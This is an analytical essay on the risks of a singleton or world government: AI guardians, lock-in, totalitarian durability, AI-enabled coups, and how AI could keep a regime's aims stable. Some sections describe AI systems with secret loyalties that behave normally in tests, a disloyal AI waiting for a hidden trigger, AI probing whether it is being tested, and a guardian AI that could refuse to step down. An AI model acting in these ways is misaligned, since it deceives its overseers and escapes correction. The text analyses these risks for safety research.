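### Variety inside a singleton

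Another way to limit the damage from bad aims is to give the singleton less to do. Bostrom's undetectable machine, for example, would enforce only a few background conditions. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that a pleasant future might have a small set of universal rules that everyone could learn and understand, instead of an AI that optimised the details of people's lives. A singleton with few rules has fewer opportunities to impose a mistake, but it can still do great harm by neglect. If it enforced only peace, it would not stop a peaceful society from torturing digital minds.

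As another safeguard, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain "an internal ecology of different societies", imitating the way independent states limit one another's failures. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, he observes, others may overtake or invade it. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may gradually reach it, and the example of better-off countries may inspire reform or revolution. None of these would help a world under a bad singleton, because there would be nothing outside it.

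Several of these mechanisms could work inside a singleton. It could guarantee everyone the right to leave their society and to learn how others live. If one region abolished private property or gave votes to digital minds, people elsewhere could then learn from the results. If the council in the earlier example had let regions define "person" for themselves, at least one might have discovered that the digital workers were suffering.

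The singleton would have to control the competition between these societies, however, or the most productive would crowd out the rest, as the previous section described. It would also have to decide which differences to tolerate, since few people would want a region to preserve slavery for the sake of variety. Most importantly, experiments in the regions can reveal the singleton's mistakes but can't force it to correct them. People who object to the rules it sets for the whole world would also have nowhere to move, unlike people who want to leave a bad region.

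### Keeping options open

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from calamity and then take its time to debate what the best kind of society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one version of a broader idea, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls "viatopia". This is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like, much as a teenager can benefit from a good education before knowing what career to choose.

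MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias tend to look terrible to later generations, and he expects ours would too. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one by one. He sees much merit in this approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the development of superintelligence. For instance, people could not use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

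His provisional list of what a viatopia would need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. People would also need to be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and institutions would need to help better arguments win. In Wiblin's interview he compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which he thinks locked in a way of making decisions that allowed for experiment, without locking in a particular outcome.

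This is the most direct attempt to allow for moral error, since it assumes from the start that present values are mistaken. It is not necessarily a proposal for a singleton. MacAskill strongly favours distributing power, although he understands why people who fear existential risk sometimes want to concentrate it. If many actors could each destroy the world, a single powerful actor might guide humanity through the danger. But he thinks such an actor would be unlikely to leave us in a position to reach a near-best future.

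However, some items on his list may be hard to combine. Keeping the risk of catastrophe very low for a long period might require an authority that could stop any power from racing ahead, and MacAskill also wants the arrangement to be hard to overturn. Strengthening these protections brings the arrangement closer to a singleton. Rules for deliberation are not neutral either, because someone has to decide who takes part, how long the debate lasts and what people may do in the meantime. People who want to settle other galaxies now, or who believe scripture has already answered the question, would see the reflection as rule by those who disagree with them.

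A long reflection would still be much easier to correct than a final order, provided that somebody could end it. If the authority protecting the debate could also prolong it forever, people would depend on its goodwill, as they would under Goertzel's nanny.

### Limits that a singleton could ignore

These proposals rely on promises about what the singleton will do later. The nanny is supposed to leave after 200 years, Yudkowsky's AI to replace itself if people would want that, and the guardian of a long reflection to accept the reflection's conclusions. But one of the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton is the ability to defeat any threat to its supremacy, including anyone who tries to enforce such a promise against its will. A nanny that people could remove after it refused to leave would therefore not fully be a singleton. If they couldn't remove it, the limit on its rule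 would hold only as long as the nanny honoured it.

Goertzel is willing to rely on the nanny's goals. He argues that the saying "absolute power corrupts absolutely" describes human psychology and need not apply to a machine. An AI designed to pursue certain goals, including its own departure, would have no reason to replace them with selfish ones. This answer is coherent, and better than any human ruler could give. But a nanny that is able to stay is a singleton even if it later chooses to leave, and the people living under it would have no remedy if its designers had made a mistake. Small annual risks would also add up. If the nanny had a 1 per cent chance each year of abandoning or reinterpreting its promise to leave, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of keeping that promise for 200 years. Even at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 82 per cent.

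Goertzel's critics can also question his comparison of the AI to a nanny. A nanny leaves when the children have grown up because the parents employ her and can dismiss her, but in Goertzel's plan no one has that power over the AI.

A constitution could restrain individual officials in a world government, but not the government as a whole. Courts and elections restrain presidents without help from foreign powers, and the parts of a world government could restrain one another in the same way. A democratic world republic might be safer than a machine for that reason. But if its courts, legislature and army agreed to cancel the next election, they could amend the constitution to allow it, and nobody outside could overrule them.

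The other possibility is to leave the means of enforcement with somebody else. For example, ten countries could each hold a switch that turned the guardian off. The guardian would then be easy to remove, but any one country could remove it to escape its rules. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given period, the guardian would have a 40 per cent chance of losing power for a bad reason. Requiring six of the ten to agree would make this far less likely. But six countries that could reliably act together would themselves be the highest authority, and the world would need some way of correcting them.

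The choice is therefore partly a matter of degree. A guardian that others can remove gives less protection against a determined great power than one that nobody can remove, and it may fail in the very emergency people built it for. But the founders of a guardian that nobody can remove have to get its aims right, and keep them right, before they hand over control. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must at some point make their last decision and have no further say. Until then they can switch the project off, and he thinks doing so would leave humanity no worse off than before.

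## How concentrated power could go wrong

Even if founders gave a singleton the right aims, they could not be sure who would run it later or how power would change those people. Bostrom treats this as a major risk. States can turn bad too, but if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation does as well.

Concentrating power does not necessarily increase the number of people we should expect to live under tyranny. Suppose that any top-level government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical this century. With ten equal and independent powers, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one becomes a tyranny, but only a one in ten billion chance that all do. With a singleton, there is a 10 per cent chance that everybody lives under tyranny. The expected share of humanity under tyranny is 10 per cent either way, but in a world of ten powers, the free ones can help to end the tyrannies.

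Real powers are not independent, because tyrannies spread through conquest and imitation. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that about a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s. The chance of universal tyranny in a multipolar world is therefore much higher than one in ten billion, though probably lower than under a singleton.

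### The loss of outside correction

When one state fails, other states can limit the damage through invasion, competition, emigration, foreign technology and the example of a better life. The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany, and in 1979 Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in under four years. Western prosperity helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe.

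A singleton would face none of these pressures. If its policies halved the world's income, it would still be the strongest power. Refugees could only move to another part of its territory, and no foreign laboratory could continue research it had suppressed. Its subjects could compare their lives only with the past, and their rulers might control what they knew about the past.

Even a well-meaning singleton could be inefficient. Bostrom expects some types to add costly layers of bureaucracy. He says that whether the gains from coordination would outweigh this depends on the singleton's design and on how serious the coordination problems are.

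The legal scholar Ilya Somin considers the loss of emigration especially serious. Somin, who supports free trade and largely open borders, argues against world government in an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. He calls moving to a better-governed place "foot voting" and thinks it works better in some ways than voting in elections. One ballot almost never changes an election's result, so voters have little reason to study the issues. People deciding where to live get the government they choose, so they have a good reason to learn about it. Somin expects voters to be even less informed in a world democracy, where Americans would have to judge policies for Africa and China, and vice versa.

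He concedes that a world government might increase foot voting by removing barriers to migration. This is a large concession, because many people who want to emigrate have no country that will take them. But he points out that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders. Moving to another region also wouldn't let people escape the world government's decisions.

A federal constitution could reserve some decisions for the regions, but Somin doubts that this arrangement would last. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government has gained power over time, often during crises. He also worries that a world democracy might become a dictatorship. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, he says, it would add up to 37 per cent over a century. But 37 per cent is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for 100 years (0.99 to the power of 100), so the risk would be 63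 per cent. An annual risk of just under 0.5 per cent would give his figure.

Nobody knows the real annual risk, and it might fall as the institutions grew older. Somin thinks it could start well above 1 per cent, because much of the population would have little experience of democracy. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, writes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, which supports Somin's concern.

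### Why totalitarian regimes softened

Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), asks why the worst governments of the twentieth century did not last longer. Totalitarian rulers control the police, the armed forces, the media and the economy to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of an official ideology. Caplan cites estimates that Maoist China killed about 65 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million and the Soviet Union 20 million. He argues that only a small fraction of this brutality was necessary to stay in power, and that the rest was an attempt to change how people behaved.

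Military defeat ended the Nazi regime after 12 years. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had been more cautious. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their regimes softened only after they died.

In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. The leaders who removed him stopped public discussion of the Party's past mistakes but did not bring back mass killing. By the 1980s, few reliable veterans of the Stalin years were left to take over. The Party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and he lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and in effect privatised agriculture.

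Caplan argues that these systems collapsed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. These leaders had lost faith in the system partly because they knew that people elsewhere were richer and happier, which senior officials were especially likely to have seen for themselves. Caplan rejects the explanation that the systems collapsed because they did not work, since Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their people starved, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

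A totalitarian regime therefore faces a dilemma. It can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, so that future leaders do not pick up foreign ideas. But then it misses out on foreign inventions and may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk. If it stays open, it will probably produce a reformist leader like Gorbachev eventually.

A world government would remove this dilemma, since there would be no freer country for its leaders to envy and no rival to overtake it. Stagnation might even make it more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule for a ruler to follow than "avoid any change that endangers the regime".

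Under Caplan's argument, a multipolar world could also be unsafe. He considers George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states divide the world. Their leaders could not compare themselves with anyone better off, so these regimes might also last a very long time. His argument depends on at least one freer society surviving, which is more likely if there are many countries.

North Korea also suggests that outside comparison can be a weak check. Its ruling family has held power since 1948, although neighbouring South Korea is now far richer. Caplan expects such regimes to lose in the long run, but nuclear weapons make it much riskier for other countries to remove North Korea's. He accepts that authoritarian governments, which oppress people without trying to remake them, have been quite durable. Many offer a reasonable standard of living, so their officials can travel abroad without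 becoming badly demoralised. Outside comparison has therefore worked better as a check on totalitarian regimes than on authoritarian ones, and a singleton would remove it.

Technology might remove the other check, the need to find loyal successors. Caplan suggests that brain scans or genetic tests could keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party. Drugs or genetic engineering could make people more docile, perhaps with less violence than in the past. If medicine could keep a dictator alive and healthy forever, succession would hardly be a problem. He thinks better surveillance would matter less, because after Stalin the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from doubters inside the Party.

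A totalitarian singleton might also be bad at preventing the disasters that justified creating it. People are afraid to report problems when criticism looks like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But he also built nuclear weapons very quickly by prioritizing them over everything else in the economy. Caplan concludes that totalitarian governments tend to miss disasters that others would see coming, but can sometimes respond more effectively once they take a danger seriously.

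He fears above all that exaggerated worries about catastrophe will persuade people to unite under a world government that later becomes totalitarian. He would accept a small risk of totalitarianism if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but he thinks people underrate moderation and inaction. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty often grew rich gradually, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. But poverty is a poor comparison for some of the dangers in this debate, because a country can survive decades of poverty while its economy grows but might not survive the first weeks of an engineered pandemic.

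### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also says how his answer would change under various conditions:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they wish | 3% |
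| The same technology exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

On these figures, the outcome is 250 times as likely if there is only one country as it is if the number of countries does not fall. But the estimates fit poorly with the rest of the chapter. If a single world state carries a 25 per cent risk, the overall risk can be 5 per cent only if the chance of such a state is at most 20 per cent. Yet Caplan writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, his overall estimate should be above 12.5 per cent.

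These numbers rest on very little evidence. There have been only a few major totalitarian regimes, and Caplan counts the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. There has never been a world government, so the 25 per cent figure is a guess based on much smaller states. He offers his estimates to make disagreements clearer and says nobody has definitive ones. In a post on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

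Other estimates are just as rough. Somin guesses that even if a world government were established, the probability of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50 percent". 80,000 Hours defines stable totalitarianism as lasting many millennia or forever, and its highly simplified calculation puts the probability at less than 1 per cent. That definition is stricter than Caplan's thousand years, so this estimate may be closer to his than it seems. Caplan's reasons for thinking a world government would increase the risk are more useful than any of these numbers.

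### The incentives of a surveillance state

A singleton might become oppressive even if its rulers wanted only to prevent disasters. Maxwell Tabarrok makes this argument about the global surveillance that Bostrom considers as protection against dangerous inventions. The state could prevent disasters only while it stayed in power, so its rulers would have a reason to crush dissent. Tabarrok thinks at least 15 per cent of the population would strongly resent such strict control. Executing all of them would kill enough people to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. Rulers might also blame unpopular minorities for hardship, as governments of many kinds have done.

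The 15 per cent figure is a guess, and people who resent a government do not necessarily resist it. Caplan's account of the Soviet Union after Stalin suggests that a government can suppress opposition by jailing relatively few people. So although mass killing is a serious possibility under a surveillance state, the state would not need it to stay in power.

Tabarrok also expects the state to block more technology than safety requires, because a society that never changes is easier to control. Europe's feudal landowners kept their position for centuries, until merchants and industrialists grew rich enough to demand a share of political power. Officials with the authority to ban dangerous inventions could also ban anything that might create a new class of rivals. A country that did this today would risk falling behind its neighbours, but a singleton would face no such competition.

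This part of the argument is particularly convincing because it does not require bad intentions. People will blame officials who approve an invention that later causes a disaster, but hardly anybody will ever know if officials ban one that would have cured a disease. Even honest officials would therefore tend to ban too much.

The state might also develop dangerous technologies itself, to stay ahead of the people it governed. Tabarrok argues that it would want military technology that nobody else had, and would stop others from developing antidotes. This is plausible while somebody is trying to conquer the world, but less so afterwards, because a singleton without rivals would have more use for cameras and police drones than for new kinds of bomb. The AI that ran its surveillance might be a greater danger, since it would observe almost everyone and could send armed police after them.

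Finally, a government that has the power to solve a problem might not use it. Tabarrok points out that few states have a national carbon tax and that most subsidise cars and fossil fuels, although they could stop. A subsidy can be worth a lot to one industry and cost each taxpayer very little, so the industry lobbies harder. A world government could spread the cost over billions of people, each of whom would have even less reason to object.

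### AI-enabled coups

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and they could refuse. Even today's dictators depend on such people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. They focus on systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to stage a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

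A leader could stage a coup by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. A president who ordered human troops to close the legislature would risk a mutiny. If the president instead used drones programmed to put presidential orders above the law, nobody would be in a position to refuse. The president could have acquired the drones legally, and the public might not learn whom they obeyed until the coup began.

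AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Someone developing a system might train it to serve them but behave normally in tests. A government could then install it throughout its armed forces without knowing who controlled it. Forethought describes such loyalties as hard to detect. This method would suit the head of an AI company, who has no army but might supply software to one.

A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves. Senior figures in a company or a government might use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers, until they were strong enough to take over. Their advantage would come from having better systems than everyone else, so the systems would not need any hidden instructions.

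*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three kinds of takeover that these methods could support: a military coup that subverts the existing armed forces, a private group building its own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders using AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

A successful coup would give the plotters control of one country, which would still need a decisive strategic advantage before they could rule the world. If a singleton already existed, one coup might be enough, which would make the singleton an extremely valuable target for insiders. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent threats to its supremacy, but insiders who took over its leadership would change who directed it without ending that supremacy.

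Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments supervise the developers and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a single secret loyalty could not compromise them all.

Some of these safeguards might only move power from one group to another. Hadshar points out that close government supervision of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely, but may make it easier for officials to abuse their own position. Audits for secret loyalties could also remove a way for a well-intentioned company to shut down systems that a government was misusing. 80,000 Hours warns that powerful people might abolish a safeguard when it became inconvenient. The safeguards work best when several institutions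 can check one another, which would be hard to arrange at the top of a singleton.

### Concentration without a coup

Power could also become concentrated gradually. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes three processes that could reinforce one another: some people would deliberately seize power, most people would lose their economic importance, and society would become worse at understanding what was happening to it.

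Nearly everyone today has labour that they can sell or withhold. A government can lock workers up, but it cannot take their labour and give it to somebody else. If AI could do all economically valuable work, a strike would no longer threaten anybody. Money would also buy more power than it does now. A billionaire who wants a hundred thousand skilled workers has to find, persuade and manage them, but a company could make as many copies of an AI worker as its computers could run. Companies with the best systems might in effect grow ten or a hundred times larger while others stayed the same size.

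Hadshar imagines that elections in the United States continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the most generous payments, and they are happy because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe. In the more extreme versions of her scenario, a handful of people control the world's important political decisions. This group would be a singleton even if nobody had proposed creating one. Somin similarly warns that a world government that isn't called one might be more dangerous, because voters would be less likely to notice it.

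Almost everyone would lose from this, including some members of today's elite, but Hadshar says they might not understand what was happening in time to stop it. Events could move so fast that journalists and judges would need AI systems to decide what deserved their attention. People would stop using systems that were obviously unreliable, so she worries more about systems that are good enough to rely on but still biased. She also allows that AI could help large numbers of people coordinate, which might make the majority more powerful than before.

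Oil states are a partial test of the economic argument. Their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue, so they depend less on taxing their citizens' work, and most have a poor democratic record. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government needs its citizens less. Norway still depends on its people's work, though, in a way that Hadshar's imagined country would not.

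Power is still far less concentrated than this. By Hadshar's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. She says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its present level. Her scenario depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, and on a few organisations keeping the best systems to themselves.

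### Whether divided power is safer

Divided power also has a terrible record. Every regime that Caplan describes arose in a world of independent states, and outside states ended Nazi rule only through a world war that killed tens of millions of people. Caplan also mentions Orwell's suggestion that hostile states help one another survive, because an external enemy keeps people committed to the regime's ideology. A singleton could prevent wars between great powers and would have no foreign enemy to blame, although its rulers could still invent enemies at home.

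A dominant power can also reduce destructive conflict without ruling everyone. Evenly matched sides may each hope to win a war, but a much weaker side usually gives in or loses quickly. From about 1990 to 2015, the United States had an exceptional lead over every other country, and wars between states were rare by historical standards.

This is evidence that dominance can coexist with peace, but not that it is safe. The same years included the Rwandan genocide, which killed more than half a million people, and the American invasion of Iraq. Nuclear deterrence and trade may also explain part of the peace. The United States was not a singleton, since Russia kept its nuclear weapons, other countries could refuse American demands, and American voters could replace their government. The Mongol conquests and European colonialism show what can happen when a much stronger power has worse aims or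 weaker restraints. Weaker peoples suffered enormously, partly because they could not resist strongly enough to deter conquest. Dominance makes war less likely mainly by making resistance hopeless, which is good only if the dominant power treats people well.

A singleton founded early by agreement might also prevent a worse one founded by force. Bostrom argues that if one state or small group gained a decisive technological lead, it might harm everyone else or take enormous resources for itself. A singleton created before anyone had such a lead could share the benefits more fairly. He adds that founding a singleton by force could be harmful and risky when its opponents are strong, but so could trying to prevent one.

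Readers argued about this when Caplan previewed his chapter on Econlib (2005). Herb Kahler thought that some kind of world order was inevitable, and that one with a democratic constitution would be much safer than an empire that emerged by accident. He argued that the democratic order's institutions could balance one another, and that a would-be despot would have no foreign threat to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Another reader, James, replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would find it easier to do so if nobody could leave. He also asked for data showing that planning made dictatorship less likely. Kahler had none, and the question is still hard to answer because nobody has tried either kind of world order.

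Bostrom similarly suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, so beginning as a democracy would not guarantee that it stayed one. He also thought it highly implausible that one country could monopolise a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology long enough to subjugate the rest, because modern communications would spread it too quickly.

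The case for founding a democratic singleton early therefore depends on how likely it is that somebody would otherwise impose one by force. Suppose a democratic world government would have a 25 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian, as Caplan estimates for a world with one country, and would prevent anyone else from taking over. Founding it would increase the risk of global tyranny if the chance of somebody otherwise imposing one by force were 10 per cent, but reduce the risk if that chance were 40 per cent.

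## What could make its rule permanent

The harm done by a bad singleton would depend largely on how long it lasted. People might recover from a century of tyranny, but perhaps not from a million years of it. No government has lasted anywhere near that long, so it matters whether the things that ended past governments would also end a singleton.

### How stable it would have to be

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has even odds of lasting about 69 years. For any small yearly chance *p*, it has even odds of lasting roughly 0.69/*p* years:

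| Even odds of lasting | Yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 69 years | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 1 million years | 0.00007% |
| 1 billion years | 0.00000007% |

A million-year regime would therefore have to be more than 14,000 times as stable as a 69-year one. It would have to bring the risk from every cause of collapse close to zero, including causes that nobody had thought of. Suppose that five causes each account for 0.2 percentage points of a 1 per cent yearly risk of collapse. A regime that eliminated four of them would still have only even odds of lasting about 350 years.

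Assadi imagines a world government that lasts a million years. Complex life will probably die out in 1 to 2 billion years as the sun changes, so even that government would cover at most 0.1 per cent of the time left to it. Competition could shape everything afterwards, so the government might do little to prevent an evolutionary future. But about 40,000 generations would live under it, and some of its decisions, such as who settles the nearest stars, could outlast it.

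### Why past regimes ended

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine why states have been unstable and whether the same causes would still apply in the future.

Foreign rivals are the only cause of change that a singleton would remove simply by existing. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Foreigners can also change a country without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to be able to defeat internal threats, but it does not specify how.

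Death forces every human ruler to hand over power. Caplan considered succession the main weakness of the communist regimes, but Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because if most dictators lose power in some other way before they grow old, stopping ageing would help them little until they had dealt with the other dangers. A singleton could avoid losing its ruler to old age only with new technology, such as medicine that stopped ageing or an AI ruler. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

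Rebellions can succeed because soldiers and officials join them or refuse to stop them, and loyal AI systems would do neither. Strong enough rebels can still defeat a loyal army, so a singleton would also need a very large advantage in weapons and wealth. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not even need to watch the population. If most citizens were AI systems, the dictator could have them designed to approve of the regime. Citizens of a permanent dictatorship might therefore look contented, with no secret opposition among them.

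Ideas change when technology changes and new generations replace old ones. Farming let larger groups live close together, which probably favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A singleton could slow such changes by designing each new generation to share the values of the last. People might also fix their own beliefs. A religious believer, for example, could alter their brain so that no evidence would shake their faith. If society eventually discovered everything important, inventions would stop disrupting it, but that could be a very long way off. Until then, a singleton would have to control research, or be so dominant that no invention could help its opponents enough to threaten its rule.

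Over a million years, even rare natural disasters could end a regime. Toby Ord has estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that one will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century. At that rate, about one in a million a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a million years if these disasters were the only threat. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run civilisation would be hardier. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity as a whole mainly because their dust could block the sun and kill crops, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

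### How AI could preserve a regime's aims

Most of these remedies depend on AI that keeps pursuing the same aims indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make this possible for a wide variety of aims, for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

An institution would first have to record its aims in enough detail, which is hard to do in writing. The people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views for us to know what they would think about dilemmas that modern technology has created. With AGI, an institution could store and consult an entire mind, such as a copy of a human mind or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

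The institution would then have to protect the record from damage. Computers can do this by keeping several copies of each digit and using the value that most copies share. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. This does not help if one accident destroys all the copies, so the institution would keep them on different continents and eventually on different planets. It could replace any lost copy from the others.

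But a perfect record doesn't guarantee faithful behaviour. AI systems have to learn about the world to be useful, and what they learn might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind whenever it faced a new dilemma. It could also start several copies, explain the facts to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If the answers depended on the order, something other than the original values would be influencing them.

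The institution could check its ordinary AI workers in a similar way. It could often reset them to a state it had already tested. If an AI researcher needed months to think about a problem, copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem could supervise it, and they would have to approve every new design. The institution could also test its workers in simulated emergencies and examine their internal computations. An AI that was trying to work out whether it was in a test would be a cause for suspicion.

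A disloyal AI might still wait for a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a very large number. To guard against this, the institution could supervise any AI that received such an input.

The institution could avoid questions that might unsettle its values however carefully it handled them. Even an incoherent set of values could survive if the institution forbade the philosophy that would expose the problem. In the extreme case, it could also halt technological progress, which would make it very stable on Earth but might leave it unable to escape when the planet became uninhabitable.

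Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. With enough computing power, it could assign each person an AI watcher. Finnveden and colleagues note that renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, each watcher would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching all 8.3 billion people would cost around $730 trillion a year, nearly six times present world GDP. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continued, the total cost would drop below 1 per cent of present GDP between about 2033 and 2058.

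The institution might not need such close surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

### What the argument assumes

The argument of Finnveden and colleagues depends on several large assumptions:

- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.
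- Somebody has solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend.
- The institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and wants to keep it.
- No outside power is strong enough to interfere.

Alignment is the most important of these, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that permanent rule would require solving only an easier version of the problem, because the AI systems would not need to be smarter than humans and their values would only have to be close to the founders' values. A dominant institution could also ban competing systems, which would allow it to check its own with slow and expensive methods. But the institution would preserve any remaining errors in alignment.

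Failing to align AI would not necessarily prevent permanent rule. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people kept building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems would probably end up in control. They don't examine whether those systems could build a stable order.

Because dominance is assumed, this argument concerns how long a singleton could last and gives no reason to think one is more likely to form. The main outside power that could still interfere would be an alien civilisation, which Earth would probably not meet for billions of years.

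Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure that it could align its AI systems and keep their values from drifting. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and regard a probability of at least 20 per cent as fairly well supported.

The uncertainty is mostly about whether the design would work at all. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it works and never fails, and an 80 per cent chance that it is flawed and carries a 1 per cent risk of collapse each year. The regime would then have a 49 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 20 per cent chance of lasting a million years. If it survived its first century, the estimated probability that the design works should rise from 20 to 41 per cent. There is no historical example of a government with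 a yearly risk of collapse as low as one in a million, but that is weak evidence about a design nobody has tried.

### Gaining permanence by stages

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years, then use those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

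Leaders could keep power forever only if their risk of losing it fell quickly enough. Suppose they had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage of their rule. They would have only a 17 per cent chance of lasting 17 stages, or about 1.3 million years. If they instead halved the risk at every stage, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, they would have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

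Rulers would have strong reasons to entrench themselves, because keeping power would help them pursue whatever they value. People have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars in southern France killed about 200,000 people. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI could make wars and political upheavals happen much faster. Rulers who wanted only to be safe for the rest of their lives might therefore need institutions far more stable than today's. Once they had built these, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

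MacAskill believes events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This personal judgement depends heavily on AGI arriving soon and greatly accelerating other technology.

MacAskill is uneasy about the term "lock-in" because it suggests that nobody can leave the fixed state, whereas a dictator might be able to change course at any time but never want to. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. His objection is reasonable, but whichever term is used, the dictator's subjects cannot correct a mistaken course themselves.

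### A ruler, a constitution, values or a ban

A singleton might make several different things permanent, and some would do much more harm than others.

A permanent ruler would be the most dangerous, because everyone else would depend on one person's character. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they might torture their enemies for entertainment. The ruler's policies would not necessarily be permanent, since a ruler could in principle change their mind or give up power, but MacAskill doubts that people with total power would reflect well.

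A permanent constitution could survive many changes of government. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might give an AGI the goal of enforcing one, and build every military and police robot to obey it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such a constitution would make the procedure for change permanent and leave the results open, although nobody outside the institution could force it to keep those routes open.

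Values can outlast rulers and constitutions, and MacAskill considers their survival much more important than that of a particular person or regime. They could become locked in without a dictator, since each generation might freely design the next to share its moral views. This could be the hardest kind of lock-in to notice, because hardly anyone would disagree with the values. For example, a generation that wrongly believed digital minds could not suffer might create successors unable to doubt it.

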